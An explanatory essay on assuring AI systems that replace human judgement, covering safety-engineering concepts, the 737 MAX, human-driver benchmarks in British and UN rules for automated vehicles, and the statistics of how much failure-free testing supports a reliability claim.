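# Assuring the Public That AI Systems Held to a Human Standard Are Safe and Fair

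## What does it take to assure a system that replaces human judgement?

AI assurance means giving other people justified confidence in a claim about an AI system, usually that it is safe enough or fair enough to use. It borrows from safety engineering, the older discipline behind railway signalling, aircraft controls and nuclear shutdown systems. The AI systems discussed here do jobs that until recently needed a person, such as driving cars, reading X-rays and scans, or choosing which benefit claimants an agency should investigate for fraud. Because people already do these jobs, and make mistakes at them, an obvious way to judge such a system is to compare it with a level of human performance, called the human benchmark.

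These jobs go wrong in different ways, and some failures are easier to notice than others. A serious car crash is obvious but rare per mile driven. The United States has a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles, which still adds up to about 35,000 deaths a year, according to Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. A missed tumour can stay hidden for months, and by then nobody may connect it with the scan. A wrongful accusation of fraud leaves no physical injury, and the agency's records may never show it as an error, because only the accused knows it is false. Bloomfield and Rushby mention how hard it was to prove the faults in Horizon, the accounting software whose figures the British Post Office used to prosecute its own branch managers, even though it was conventional software with code that an expert could read.

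### The vocabulary, with a smoke alarm

Suppose the maker of a household smoke alarm requires it to sound, at a stated loudness, within thirty seconds of smoke reaching a stated density. This requirement is a specification, a statement of what the system must do that is precise enough to check its behaviour against. The maker then fills a chamber with smoke, starts a stopwatch and listens. This is verification, which means showing that a system meets its stated requirements.

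Suppose a sleeping child does not wake at that loudness. Every alarm in the factory can pass the chamber test and the child is still in danger, because the requirement was wrong. Catching this error requires validation, which means showing that the stated requirements are right for the system's real use.

The alarm also has an operating domain, the conditions in which its maker designed it to work and permits its use. These might include bedrooms and hallways but not kitchens, where people fry food. Finally, the maker has to persuade somebody else, perhaps a regulator or a landlord, that the alarm is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The alarm's safety case would use the chamber tests, the research on sleeping children and the warning about kitchens to support the claim that a family with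 this alarm in the hallway will wake in time. The term "assurance" covers all of this work.

### Eight steps to a flight control system

Engineers of critical systems do the same things at far greater length. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) condenses the process for a system like an autopilot into eight steps.

1. Engineers describe the environment: the aeroplane and its aerodynamics, the weather, the sensors and how often each one fails, the pilots.
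2. They write system requirements, which state what the system must bring about in that environment, such as holding the aeroplane's altitude within a certain range.
3. In hazard analysis they look for circumstances that could lead to harm. One is the nose pitching down when nobody has commanded it.
4. They write safety requirements, which constrain the system and set acceptable failure rates. In civil aviation, for instance, no single fault may cause a catastrophe.
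5. In requirements validation they check that the safety requirements deal with every hazard. A remedy can bring a hazard of its own (a fire-suppression system can itself fail), so they repeat the analysis until it settles.
6. They write a system specification, which in Bloomfield and Rushby's narrower use of the word describes how the system will work. In plain terms this is the design. Any new hazard that comes to light sends them back to the safety requirements.
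7. They build the system and verify that the design and the finished product satisfy the safety requirements.
8. They assemble an assurance case, a broader name for a safety case, on which an authority decides whether the aeroplane may carry passengers.

Verification is slow and expensive but not sophisticated. It consists mostly of code review, automated scans for errors, and testing, with very little mathematical proof. Even so, Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification. They trace all of them to requirements validation, sometimes with mistakes in the earlier steps or in the organisations involved. The engineers had built what the requirements specified, but the requirements were wrong. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX.

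### The 737 MAX

The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added a software function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). It used a single sensor to read the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. When the reading passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) summarises Indonesia's accident report, which lists the reliance on a single sensor among nine contributing factors.

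Boeing's hazard analysis considered MCAS switching on when it should not. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a review by the US accident investigation agency, Boeing classed this event as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". It chose this grade because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it promptly. Boeing tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. But it did not simulate a false angle-of-attack reading, one of the faults that could set MCAS off, so the test pilots did not experience the shaking control column and the airspeed and altitude warnings that such a fault also produces.

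On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right. In about the last six minutes, the stabiliser automatically trimmed the nose down more than twenty times, and 189 people died. On 10 March 2019, the sensors on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 differed by 59 degrees, and 157 people died. The NTSB found that the crews, faced with several alarms at once, had not reacted as Boeing assumed they would.

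Daniels (2020), in *Correctness by Construction*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, saw no evidence that the MCAS software had broken its requirements. The requirements called for unsafe behaviour, apparently because the engineers had considered a single activation but not a series of them. Boeing and the US regulator suggested that the aeroplane's certification had complied with the rules. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, treats that compliance as an indictment of the rules.

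Bloomfield and Rushby's rule looks sound as a strong tendency, but it is probably too absolute as they state it. One section of the House report is titled "MCAS Did Not Meet Its Own Design Requirements". If that is right, checking the design against the requirements, which Bloomfield and Rushby count as verification, should also have caught the problem. Two Airbus incidents fit the rule imperfectly too, though nobody died in either. In 2008 a Qantas A330 pitched down violently and injured over 100 people. According to the SIDC, a Belgian solar-weather centre, investigators attributed this partly to a design limitation in the flight-control software. In October 2025 an A320 upset left 22 people with minor injuries. Daniels (2026) reports in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that Airbus found a recent software release vulnerable to cosmic rays flipping bits in the computer, though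 the official investigation was then still open.

### What changes when a system learns

Developers train a machine-learning system to recognise pedestrians from examples instead of writing the rules themselves. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describes the process. Developers collect examples, such as street photographs, and people label what each one contains. A training algorithm runs the examples through a neural network, which is a very large formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. The algorithm scores the network's errors with a measure called the loss, and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to reduce it. The loss rarely reaches zero, and even if it did, the network could still get the next photograph wrong.

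All this produces a list of numbers. If the smoke alarm were replaced with a camera that its maker had trained on pictures of smoky and clear rooms, the maker could still put it in the test chamber. But if someone asked why it would work in a room unlike any in the pictures, the maker could point only to the pictures and the test results, not to a design.

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that learning undermines two of their eight steps, the system specification and verification. For general-purpose models, the first five steps are also undermined, because the developer does not know where customers will use the model. Unfortunately, verification is the part of the process that has worked so well in aviation, while hazard analysis and requirements validation, where the MCAS mistakes were made, get no easier when the system learns.

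Assuring such a system involves three related difficulties. The first is that a learned system has no complete specification. An ordinary component has a written one, but for a learned component, as the National Academies put it, the training examples are the specification. The examples can never cover every input, so safety depends on assuming that inputs that fall between the examples should get answers that fall between the known ones. Writing the requirement in words does not help much, because nobody knows how to state, in terms a computer could check, that an image contains a car. *Safety*, a chapter of a textbook on machine learning in production, goes further and questions whether engineers can always say what a correct output would be. A system can also learn the wrong lesson from its examples, as did one that was meant to tell bears from dogs but relied on snow in the background.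 For a fraud detector the trouble may start earlier, because the examples are often past investigations. If the agency investigated the wrong people, its errors are part of the specification.

Another difficulty is that a neural network has no design to inspect. Bloomfield and Rushby say that traditional assurance requires a near-complete understanding of how the critical parts work. A reviewer can trace a line of aircraft code to the requirement it serves, but nobody can do this with a billion weights. The National Academies committee notes that engineers cannot look inside a large network to find the gaps in what it has learned. Some of those gaps are bizarre. After a change to a photograph that was too slight to see, one well-known network labelled a school bus as an ostrich. Researchers are working on ways to explain what happens inside networks, which would help with inspection but would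 not supply the missing specification.

There are also too many situations to test. The National Academies committee calls roads and hospitals open worlds, in which new things turn up even inside the operating domain. *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026) describes how a number of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights on when a power cut in San Francisco put traffic signals out of action in December 2025. Ideally a system would recognise when it had left its operating domain and stop safely, but it often needs learned components to do so. A car whose makers permit it only on motorways, by day and in good weather, can check its position by satellite, but it has to use its cameras to check for fog, and the cameras' software makes mistakes. The committee adds that such detection relies on assumptions about what new things will turn up,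 and nobody can check those assumptions before release.

Aircraft also meet endless situations, but their engineers can reason about flights they have never tested because they understand the design. Without a specification and a readable design, assurance has to depend mostly on testing. The mathematical guarantees available for neural networks cover only narrow kinds of disturbance and do not extend to the large networks in use, so verification has to rely on testing, according to the committee.

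### The National Academies' finding

The National Academies committee says its most important finding is that learned components will not deliver the promised performance or safety unless machine-learning researchers and safety engineers reconcile their different methods, standards and cultures. Machine-learning researchers mostly measure how accurate a component is by itself, while safety engineers want to know how the whole system can fail and what happens then.

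The best image-recognition program cited by the National Academies correctly labels 97.0 percent of the pictures in a standard test. They compare this with a common baseline for safety-critical systems, an error rate of one in a billion. The comparison is loose, since a mislabelled picture does not necessarily cause a crash, and a car's cameras capture the same lorry in many successive frames, while its radar may detect it too. But the comparison need not be exact to support the committee's conclusion that existing machine-learning methods cannot close the gap alone, and that engineers must design systems that stay safe when a learned component makes a mistake. The committee's evidence runs only to the end of 2024, and AI models have become much more capable since. However, a higher average score is still weak evidence about rare cases, because training tends to sacrifice accuracy on rare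 cases for accuracy on common ones.

Engineers cannot decide alone how safe a system must be. The National Academies define safety as risk below a tolerable level, and say that setting the level requires dialogue among engineers, companies, regulators and the public. Their study covers only physical harm to people, property and the environment. They say fairness deserves serious attention, but leave it to others. The study therefore gives an agency buying a fraud detector no guidance on how many wrongful accusations would be too many.

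## Which human must the system match, and can that be written as a requirement?

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims to make driverless cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That phrase is not yet a specification. To test a car against it, an engineer must first know which drivers count as careful, on which roads and in what weather, and whether to compare their crashes or the way they drive.

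### Four candidate drivers

*Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper from the Department for Transport, describes three benchmarks that the law reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland considered when they reviewed the law on driverless cars. A car might have to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who replied to the reviewers agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about the rest. Waymo, the American driverless taxi company, has used a fourth benchmark, an imaginary driver who never looks away from the road.

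Whether a driverless car meets a human standard can depend on which drivers it is compared with. In an invented example, drivers in a city have 100 injury crashes per 100 million miles. Drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones cover a tenth of those miles but have 40 of the crashes. The rest have 60 crashes in 90 million miles, or about 67 per 100 million. A driverless car that has 80 injury crashes per 100 million miles on the same roads is safer than the average driver but more dangerous than the average sober, rested and attentive driver.

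Suppose investigators blame the car for five of its 80 crashes, so it fails the no-fault benchmark. If a software update eliminates those five, the car passes, although its remaining 75 crashes are still more than the careful drivers' 67. Such a car obeys the rules but is poor at avoiding people who break them. Engineers could expose this weakness by comparing the car with the attentive driver. They would reconstruct each of the 75 crashes and work out whether an alert person in the same position would have stopped or swerved in time. If the alert person would have avoided 30 of them, the car has 30 failures that the no-fault benchmark did not count.

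The careful driver's crash rate is hard to calculate. Police can often tell whether a driver who crashed was drunk, but nobody records how many miles people drive sober, rested and paying attention.

### Britain's draft principles

The Act requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which ministers must consider when deciding whether to authorise a vehicle. The statement must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that Britain's roads are safer with these vehicles than they would be without them.

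A fleet could match careful drivers without reducing total injuries, or the reverse. Driverless taxis might be as safe per mile as careful drivers and still lead to more injuries if passengers switched from buses and traffic grew. A fleet only a little safer than the average driver might reduce injuries if it mostly replaced drunk drivers.

The draft that the Department for Transport published on 17 June 2026 sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, as a minimum, although the Act would have allowed a higher one. The department says this is already above the average, because average drivers include people who are skilled but careless, and people who are drunk or distracted. It does not define the careful driver with a crash rate. Instead it describes how such a driver behaves, which is also how most respondents to its 2025 call for evidence had answered the question.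 In summary, the ten principles require a self-driving vehicle to:

1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code;
2. keep control of itself at all times;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards;
4. adapt to the road and the weather;
5. behave predictably;
6. improve road safety for everyone, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group;
7. interact safely with other road users, especially those most at risk in a collision;
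8. interact safely with the emergency services;
9. drive itself only within the limits of its design;
10. take account of the territory where it will work.

British driving-test officials have adapted the framework examiners use to assess drivers for automated vehicles, initially for commercial pilot schemes. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane-keeping systems. Its benchmark for a careful and competent driver is someone good enough to be admitted to training as a driving examiner.

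Most of the principles still need a lot of work before an engineer could check a car against them. A car must adapt to the weather, for instance, but the draft does not specify how far it should keep from a lorry in fog. The *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) from ITS UK, a trade body for transport technology, supports the draft but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. The tenth principle is more exact than it first appears. If a developer relies on a comparison with human drivers, the data should come from comparable places and represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. A company that showed only that its cars outperform the average driver in Phoenix would not meet this principle.

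The department believes that if vehicles behave carefully and competently, the fleet as a whole will be as safe as careful and competent drivers, and the roads will be safer. This is probably the weakest step in its reasoning. The human driving test also checks behaviour, yet RoSPA's *Automated vehicles* (2025), a submission from Britain's main accident-prevention charity, cites a figure that one in five novice drivers crashes in the first year. An examiner can at least assume that a candidate who stops for a pedestrian in a raincoat would also stop for one in an unusual costume, but nobody can assume this about a learned system.

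### Why the draft contains no number

Some people suggested a numerical standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or matching the safest few per cent of drivers. The Department for Transport gives several reasons for leaving it out. Proving that a vehicle met such a target would take a lot of data, and British deployments will be too small in the short to medium term to give statistically significant results. The right comparison is also uncertain, because safety varies between types of road, local data are limited, and some police forces have struggled to record collisions reliably. Collision figures would also arrive too late for ministers to use when deciding whether to authorise a vehicle.

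These are good reasons not to make systems meet a numerical threshold before they are allowed on the road, but weaker reasons for having no number at all. The government must report every year on how well the fleet is meeting the two statutory aims, both of which are comparisons. Whoever writes that report will have to choose a human crash rate to compare the fleet with, and it would be better to choose it before the results come in.

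### The case for a higher standard, and against it

The government received 80 responses to its 2025 call for evidence, 65 of them from organisations. None came from a disability group or a university. According to the Department for Transport's summary, a number of respondents thought the careful and competent standard was too low. They argued that it accepts the current number of deaths and serious injuries, and that it is unambitious for a machine that does not get distracted and may detect objects better than a person. RoSPA wants the standard to be "a floor, not a ceiling", because even careful drivers have momentary lapses. A committee of the UK Parliament had earlier called the same ambition "too weak and too vague".

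Others replied that a higher standard would mean longer checks and higher costs, which could keep some companies out and delay any safety benefit from the vehicles. One worried that overly cautious cars would disrupt other drivers. Industry respondents added that nobody had defined a standard above "careful and competent" or shown how to measure one.

The department relies on this last argument, but it applies nearly as well to the standard the department chose. The department concedes in its paper that no clear definition of careful and competent driving emerged from the responses. British courts use the phrase in cases of careless and dangerous driving, but a court looks back at one incident and decides whether the driver fell short, and some respondents pointed out that the case law contains no absolute standard. The argument about delay is stronger. If today's systems are already safer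 than the average driver, more people die with every year of waiting, provided the systems' safety record would carry over to British roads.

### Since the consultation closed

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and by late November the government had apparently not published a final version. MPs debated driverless vehicles on 25 November, when the transport minister Justin Madders confirmed that regulators would keep monitoring the vehicles once they were in use. Two days later Salisbury (2026), in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*, still called the statement a draft and reported the Institute of the Motor Industry's complaint that it contains no competence requirements for the people who repair and recalibrate the vehicles. A comparison with human drivers makes this gap easy to miss, because a human driver has no sensors that a mechanic must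 realign after a bump.

The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (October 2026) reports that operators base their safety comparisons with human drivers on studies in American cities. The committee was not convinced that these studies would apply to London's complex roads. The government expects the full regulatory framework by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026), a summary of ministerial correspondence.

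### The UN's careful driver

The UN body that sets international vehicle standards adopted a regulation on automated driving in June 2026. The draft, as the Department for Transport quotes it, requires "as a general concept" that an automated driving system be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. According to Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's blog, the regulation does not prescribe fixed tests and leaves the manufacturer to argue that its system meets the standard.

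Manufacturers also have considerable influence over how the careful driver is defined. On 31 May 2026 Britain proposed an explanation of the clause for UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), which accompanies the regulation. Manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply the concept, allowing for national differences. They could use a reference driver (a model or dataset that represents how a person would perform) or show that the vehicle behaves as a careful driver does. Under a fuller version of the proposal, also summarised by UNECE, they could combine the two methods, neither of which is presumed better, and should select and interpret data on human drivers appropriately.

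This flexibility makes sense while nobody knows which approach works best. But two manufacturers could meet the same clause by comparing their cars with quite different people, and a regulator who sees only that both passed would not know which car was safer.

### Waymo's attentive driver

One respondent to the British call for evidence suggested that a car should react in less than 1.6 seconds, which courts treat as a reasonable time for a person to perceive a danger and respond. A single number like this is easy to check, but it describes people poorly because they react quickly to sudden, obvious dangers and slowly to those that develop gradually.

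Waymo's researchers tried to do better with a model called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". Engström and colleagues described how it calculates response times in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (2022). The modelled driver starts with an expectation, such as that a van at a side road will wait. As the van creeps forward, evidence against that expectation builds up, and the driver's response time depends on how fast it builds. The driver then brakes or swerves about as hard as a person would. The researchers fitted the response times to real crashes and near-crashes.

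Scanlon and colleagues, also at Waymo, used the model in a 2022 study of reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. They simulated each crash from the position of a road user who had to respond to someone else's mistake, first with NIEON driving and then with Waymo's software. NIEON avoided 62.5 percent of the crashes, and Waymo's software avoided 75 percent. Compared with the original crashes, NIEON reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 84 percent, and Waymo's software reduced it by 93 percent.

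The study shows that researchers can define an attentive human driver precisely enough to simulate one on a computer, and that more than a third of these crashes would have happened even with constant attention. Under the no-fault benchmark, none of the crashes would have counted against the car, whatever it did, because another road user had started each one.

The comparison with NIEON is much weaker as evidence that Waymo's cars are safe. The set of crashes was small, so the difference between 62.5 and 75 percent reflects only a few cases, and Waymo built both the driving system and the benchmark. NIEON also responds only after a conflict has begun, whereas a careful driver might have slowed down before the van moved. The Department for Transport says only that an ideal driver of this sort "may resemble" a careful and competent one, under some definitions.

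### Specifying sight without defining a pedestrian

NIEON's reaction starts from what is happening on the road, which a real car must first recognise. Nobody can define a pedestrian for a computer, so a requirement to "detect pedestrians as well as a person does" seems hard to specify. Hu, Marsso, Czarnecki and colleagues avoid part of this problem in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) by leaving the object undefined. They require that any change to an image that does not affect a person's decision should not affect the machine's either.

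To make this checkable, the researchers needed to know how much change people can tolerate. They altered ordinary photographs in eight ways, such as blurring them or changing the brightness, and used a measure based on human vision to score how much visual information each picture had lost. Then they asked about 2,000 people to recognise what was in the pictures, and looked for the score at which people began to perform worse. That score becomes the limit in the requirement. For example, if people cope with blur up to 0.6 on the scale, the machine must too.

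The requirement has two versions. In one, the machine must be as accurate on the altered pictures as on the originals, as long as the alteration stays within the human limit. In the other, it must give the same answer before and after such an alteration, whether or not the answer is right, so testers can use unlabelled pictures. The researchers checked 13 existing image classifiers against these requirements and found weaknesses that other methods had missed.

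*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024), by members of the same group, extended the experiments to 14 kinds of image damage and 7,718 people. The tests covered the whole range from untouched to unrecognisable images. The gap between people and the networks of the time was larger than earlier benchmarks had suggested. Some kinds of damage had much the same effect on people as others, so future testers may be able to run fewer human experiments.

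This method is real progress because it replaces "as good as a person" with a threshold that anyone can measure again. But it covers only robustness, not recognition as a whole. A network that never learned to recognise a person in a wheelchair could miss that person in every version of a picture and still meet the requirement to keep giving the same answer. The method also covers only the alterations that somebody thought to include, so a test with blurred photographs would not show whether the network can recognise a pedestrian half hidden behind a bin. The threshold comes from people classifying photographs on a screen, not driving in the rain at night, so a car maker would have to repeat the experiments with road scenes and decide whose eyesight to use.

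### The semantic gap

In *Mind the Gaps* (2020), Burton, Habli, Lawton and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states. They give three causes: the environment is too complex and unpredictable to describe fully, the system itself is complex and unpredictable, and people are handing over decisions that they used to make themselves.

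The third cause explains why a legal phrase as loose as "careful and competent" has worked for so long, since human drivers fill in what it leaves out. They know without being told that a ball rolling into the road may have a child behind it, and that they may cross a solid white line to get round a fallen tree. When a machine takes over the driving, somebody has to make these judgements in advance, by writing a rule, choosing training examples or setting a threshold. In the 737 MAX, Boeing's engineers left a gap of this sort in a function that did one narrow task with one sensor reading. A system that drives a car in city traffic can have far more of them.

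Under the proposed UN guidance, the manufacturer makes most of these judgements. A regulator therefore needs to examine the manufacturer's idea of a careful driver as closely as the test results, because a car can pass every comparison if the human it is compared with is badly chosen.

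## How much testing would be enough?

Suppose a regulator and a manufacturer have agreed on a human benchmark and turned it into a failure rate. The obvious way to check whether the system meets it is to run the system many times and count the failures. A short calculation shows how much the best possible result, no failures, would prove.

### What a clean record proves

Let p be the highest failure probability that the regulator will accept in one trial, which might be a mile of driving, a scan or a benefit claim. A system that fails with probability p gets through one trial safely with probability 1 − p. If the trials are independent, so that the result of one does not change the odds in another, it gets through n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This number shrinks as n grows. Once it has fallen to 5 percent, a clean record would take remarkable luck for a system as bad as p, and even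 more luck for a worse one. The tester can then claim with 95 percent confidence that the true failure probability is below p. For any confidence level C, the tester sets (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 1 − C and solves for n:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so 95 percent confidence takes about 3/p trials and 99 percent confidence takes about 4.6/p.

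If the target is one failure in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. A trial counts only if the system could have failed in the relevant way. A hospital testing whether a program misses fewer than one tumour in 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 scans that contain tumours. If one screening scan in 100 contains a tumour, the hospital has to collect about three million scans and establish the ground truth for them, meaning the correct answers used to score the program.

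Confidence of 95 percent means that a system right at the limit would fail this test 19 times in 20, not that a system that passes has a 95 percent chance of being safe. Systems safer than the limit can also fail. One that is twice as safe as the limit requires has a 78 percent chance of failing at least once in the 30,000 trials, and one that is ten times as safe has a 26 percent chance. A developer who wants to be confident of passing therefore needs a system far safer than the regulator requires.

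### From 275 million miles to 11 billion

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, applied the formula to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so p is 0.0000000109 per mile. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. At the time Google's 55 test cars had driven 1.3 million miles on their own in six years. Commercial fleets have since grown well beyond 100 cars, so they can cover the required miles sooner. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, though it would not show that the cars were worse than human drivers.

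It takes much longer to show that the cars are a little better than people. Suppose they really have 20 percent fewer deaths per mile. Over 275 million miles, human drivers would have about three deaths and the cars between two and three, and nobody could tell that difference from luck. Over 5 billion miles, the expected numbers are 54 and 43. A count that averages 43 typically varies by about its square root, between six and seven, so a gap of 11 begins to be distinguishable from chance. More miles help because the gap grows in proportion to the distance, while the random variation grows only with the square root of the distance.

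Kalra and Paddock's formula expresses the same idea. If h is the human death rate per mile and r is the cars' true rate, the distance required is

n = r × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − r))²

The figure 1.645 corresponds to 95 percent confidence, and 0.842 corresponds to an 80 percent chance that cars that really are better will pass. With both, demonstrating a 20 percent improvement takes 11 billion miles. Without 0.842, it would take 5 billion miles, but the better cars would have only a 50 percent chance of passing. Because the gap h − r is squared, smaller improvements take far more miles to demonstrate. An improvement of 5 percent takes 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years of driving for the fleet of 100.

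Less serious events are more common, so testing for them takes less driving. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's results at 95 percent confidence, and the last column also assumes an 80 percent chance of success.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without any, to match the human rate | Miles to show a 20 percent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
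| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

A company can realistically drive the distances in the last two rows. But by one estimate, people do not report 60 percent of crashes and 25 percent of injuries, so the human rate is uncertain. A good record on minor crashes is also only indirect evidence about deaths, because a car that brakes promptly in traffic may have few minor crashes and still, on rare occasions, fail to detect a pedestrian when driving at full speed.

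The benchmark also changes over time. *Addressing Americas Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026), from the transport research group TRIP, puts the American death rate per 100 million miles at 1.15 in 2015, 1.38 in 2021 and 1.10 in 2025. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* gives a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026. To claim to match the 2021 rate, a fleet would need to drive about 217 million miles without a death, and to claim to match the early 2026 rate, about 294 million. A fleet with 250 million such miles could therefore claim to match the drivers of 2021 but not those of early 2026.

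Only a large fleet in public use can cover such distances, so nobody can drive them before release. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) describes the resulting dilemma. Cars that go on sale early might improve faster and save more lives in the end, but a crash by an unready car could turn the public against the whole industry.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation is much stricter. For each of an aircraft's many critical systems, engineers usually quote a target of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even this rate leaves about one chance in ten that a given system will fail catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

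In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* why testing cannot confirm extremely low failure rates. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running ten copies continuously would wait about 114,000 years on average to see the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

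Butler and Finelli examined whether developers could save testing time by extrapolating from how much less often a program fails after each fix. They used data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to less than 0.001 after the sixth. On that trend, developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

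Littlewood and Strigini explain this as a law of diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the ones that remain are harder to find, and fixing each one improves the program less. In data from IBM's large systems, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one.

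### Why several versions do not solve the problem

Engineers protect against broken hardware by installing spares, and they can try something similar with software. Three teams write separate programs from the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote. If each program fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. Tests showing that each program fails no more than once in a million runs would then support a much stronger claim about the combined system.

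Separately written programs do not fail independently, however. To test this, Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written and ran each on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason is that programmers make similar mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini add a subtler one, which is that some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably difficult, so another version is more likely to fail on it too, even if the two teams never communicated.

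Several versions usually do better than one, but nobody can tell how much better without measuring how often they fail together. For a very reliable system, that measurement takes as long as the original test. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times more often than independence would suggest. Testers who ran them for a century would probably never see a joint failure. Two neural networks trained on similar photographs could well fail together too, since an unusual pedestrian missing from one collection is likely to be missing from the other.

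### The modest claims that testing can support

Littlewood and Strigini give a rule for someone who starts with no opinion about a system. After it has run for a given time without failing, there is a 50:50 chance that it will run for the same time again before it fails. A thousand hours without failure, for example, give an even chance of another thousand. An assessor who finishes a thousand-hour test believing that the system will probably last a million hours must have more or less believed it at the start. That belief is reasonable if other evidence supports it, but the test has added very little support.

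British nuclear regulators' guidelines told designers never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, or occasions when it has to act. Plants that need more protection must get it from a separate system. At the Sizewell B power station, software shuts down the reactor in an emergency, with a much simpler hard-wired system as backup. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, recounts that the software was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Experts agreed that the evidence supported only one failure in 1,000, and a review of the whole plant's safety case found this sufficient. Showing the stricter figure with 99 percent confidence takes about 46,000 demands without a failure, and engineers also ran a test on that scale.

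Civil aviation's software guidelines prescribe good development practice instead of setting a numerical limit on software errors, because the committee that wrote them did not trust the available estimation methods. Littlewood and Strigini rightly objected that good practice does not establish a failure rate, although the record of modern airliners suggests that it has worked well. But much of that practice depends on a readable design, which a neural network lacks.

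Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that the strongest claim testing can support depends on the system and on how much testing its developer can afford. They reject a common reading of their earlier work, that testing can never support a claim stronger than one failure in 10,000 or 100,000. Cheap computers have raised the limit, since a developer can now simulate huge numbers of demands. The main doubt then shifts to the test equipment and to the test oracle, the means of telling whether an output is right. More tests will not reveal a kind of error that the oracle cannot detect.

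### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The zero-failure formula is mathematically correct, but it assumes that the trials are independent, that the system stays the same, and that testers draw cases in the same proportions as real use would. Real AI systems don't fit any of these assumptions well. In an email that Jones (2025) reproduces in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini defends the RAND conclusion and notes that it assumes that neither the car nor the pattern of driving changes.

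Trials are not independent when the same cause affects many of them. A thousand cars driving the same streets on the same sunny afternoon provide less evidence than a thousand independent trials would. Many cars can also fail at the same time, as Waymo's did in the San Francisco power cut. In medicine, testing a program on 30,000 scans from one machine reveals little about how well it will work on images from another manufacturer's machine.

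Each update changes the system being tested, and a bad fix could do unlimited harm. Littlewood therefore recommends the cautious policy of treating a program as new after every fix and counting only the failure-free running since then. A driverless car that gets new software every few weeks would never reach 275 million miles under this rule. The rule is probably too strict for a small change to a well-understood program, but it is harder to relax for a neural network, because nobody can tell by inspecting the network which behaviour retraining has changed.

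The remaining assumption is about the operational profile, or how often each kind of situation occurs in real use. Suppose a car fails once in a million trips in clear weather and once in 10,000 trips in fog. In a city where one trip in 1,000 is foggy, it fails about 1.1 times per million trips. In a city where one trip in 20 is foggy, the same car fails about six times per million. Even a well-run test in the first city would underestimate the failure rate in the second. The profile also changes over time, as councils build new roads or fraudsters learn what a detector flags.

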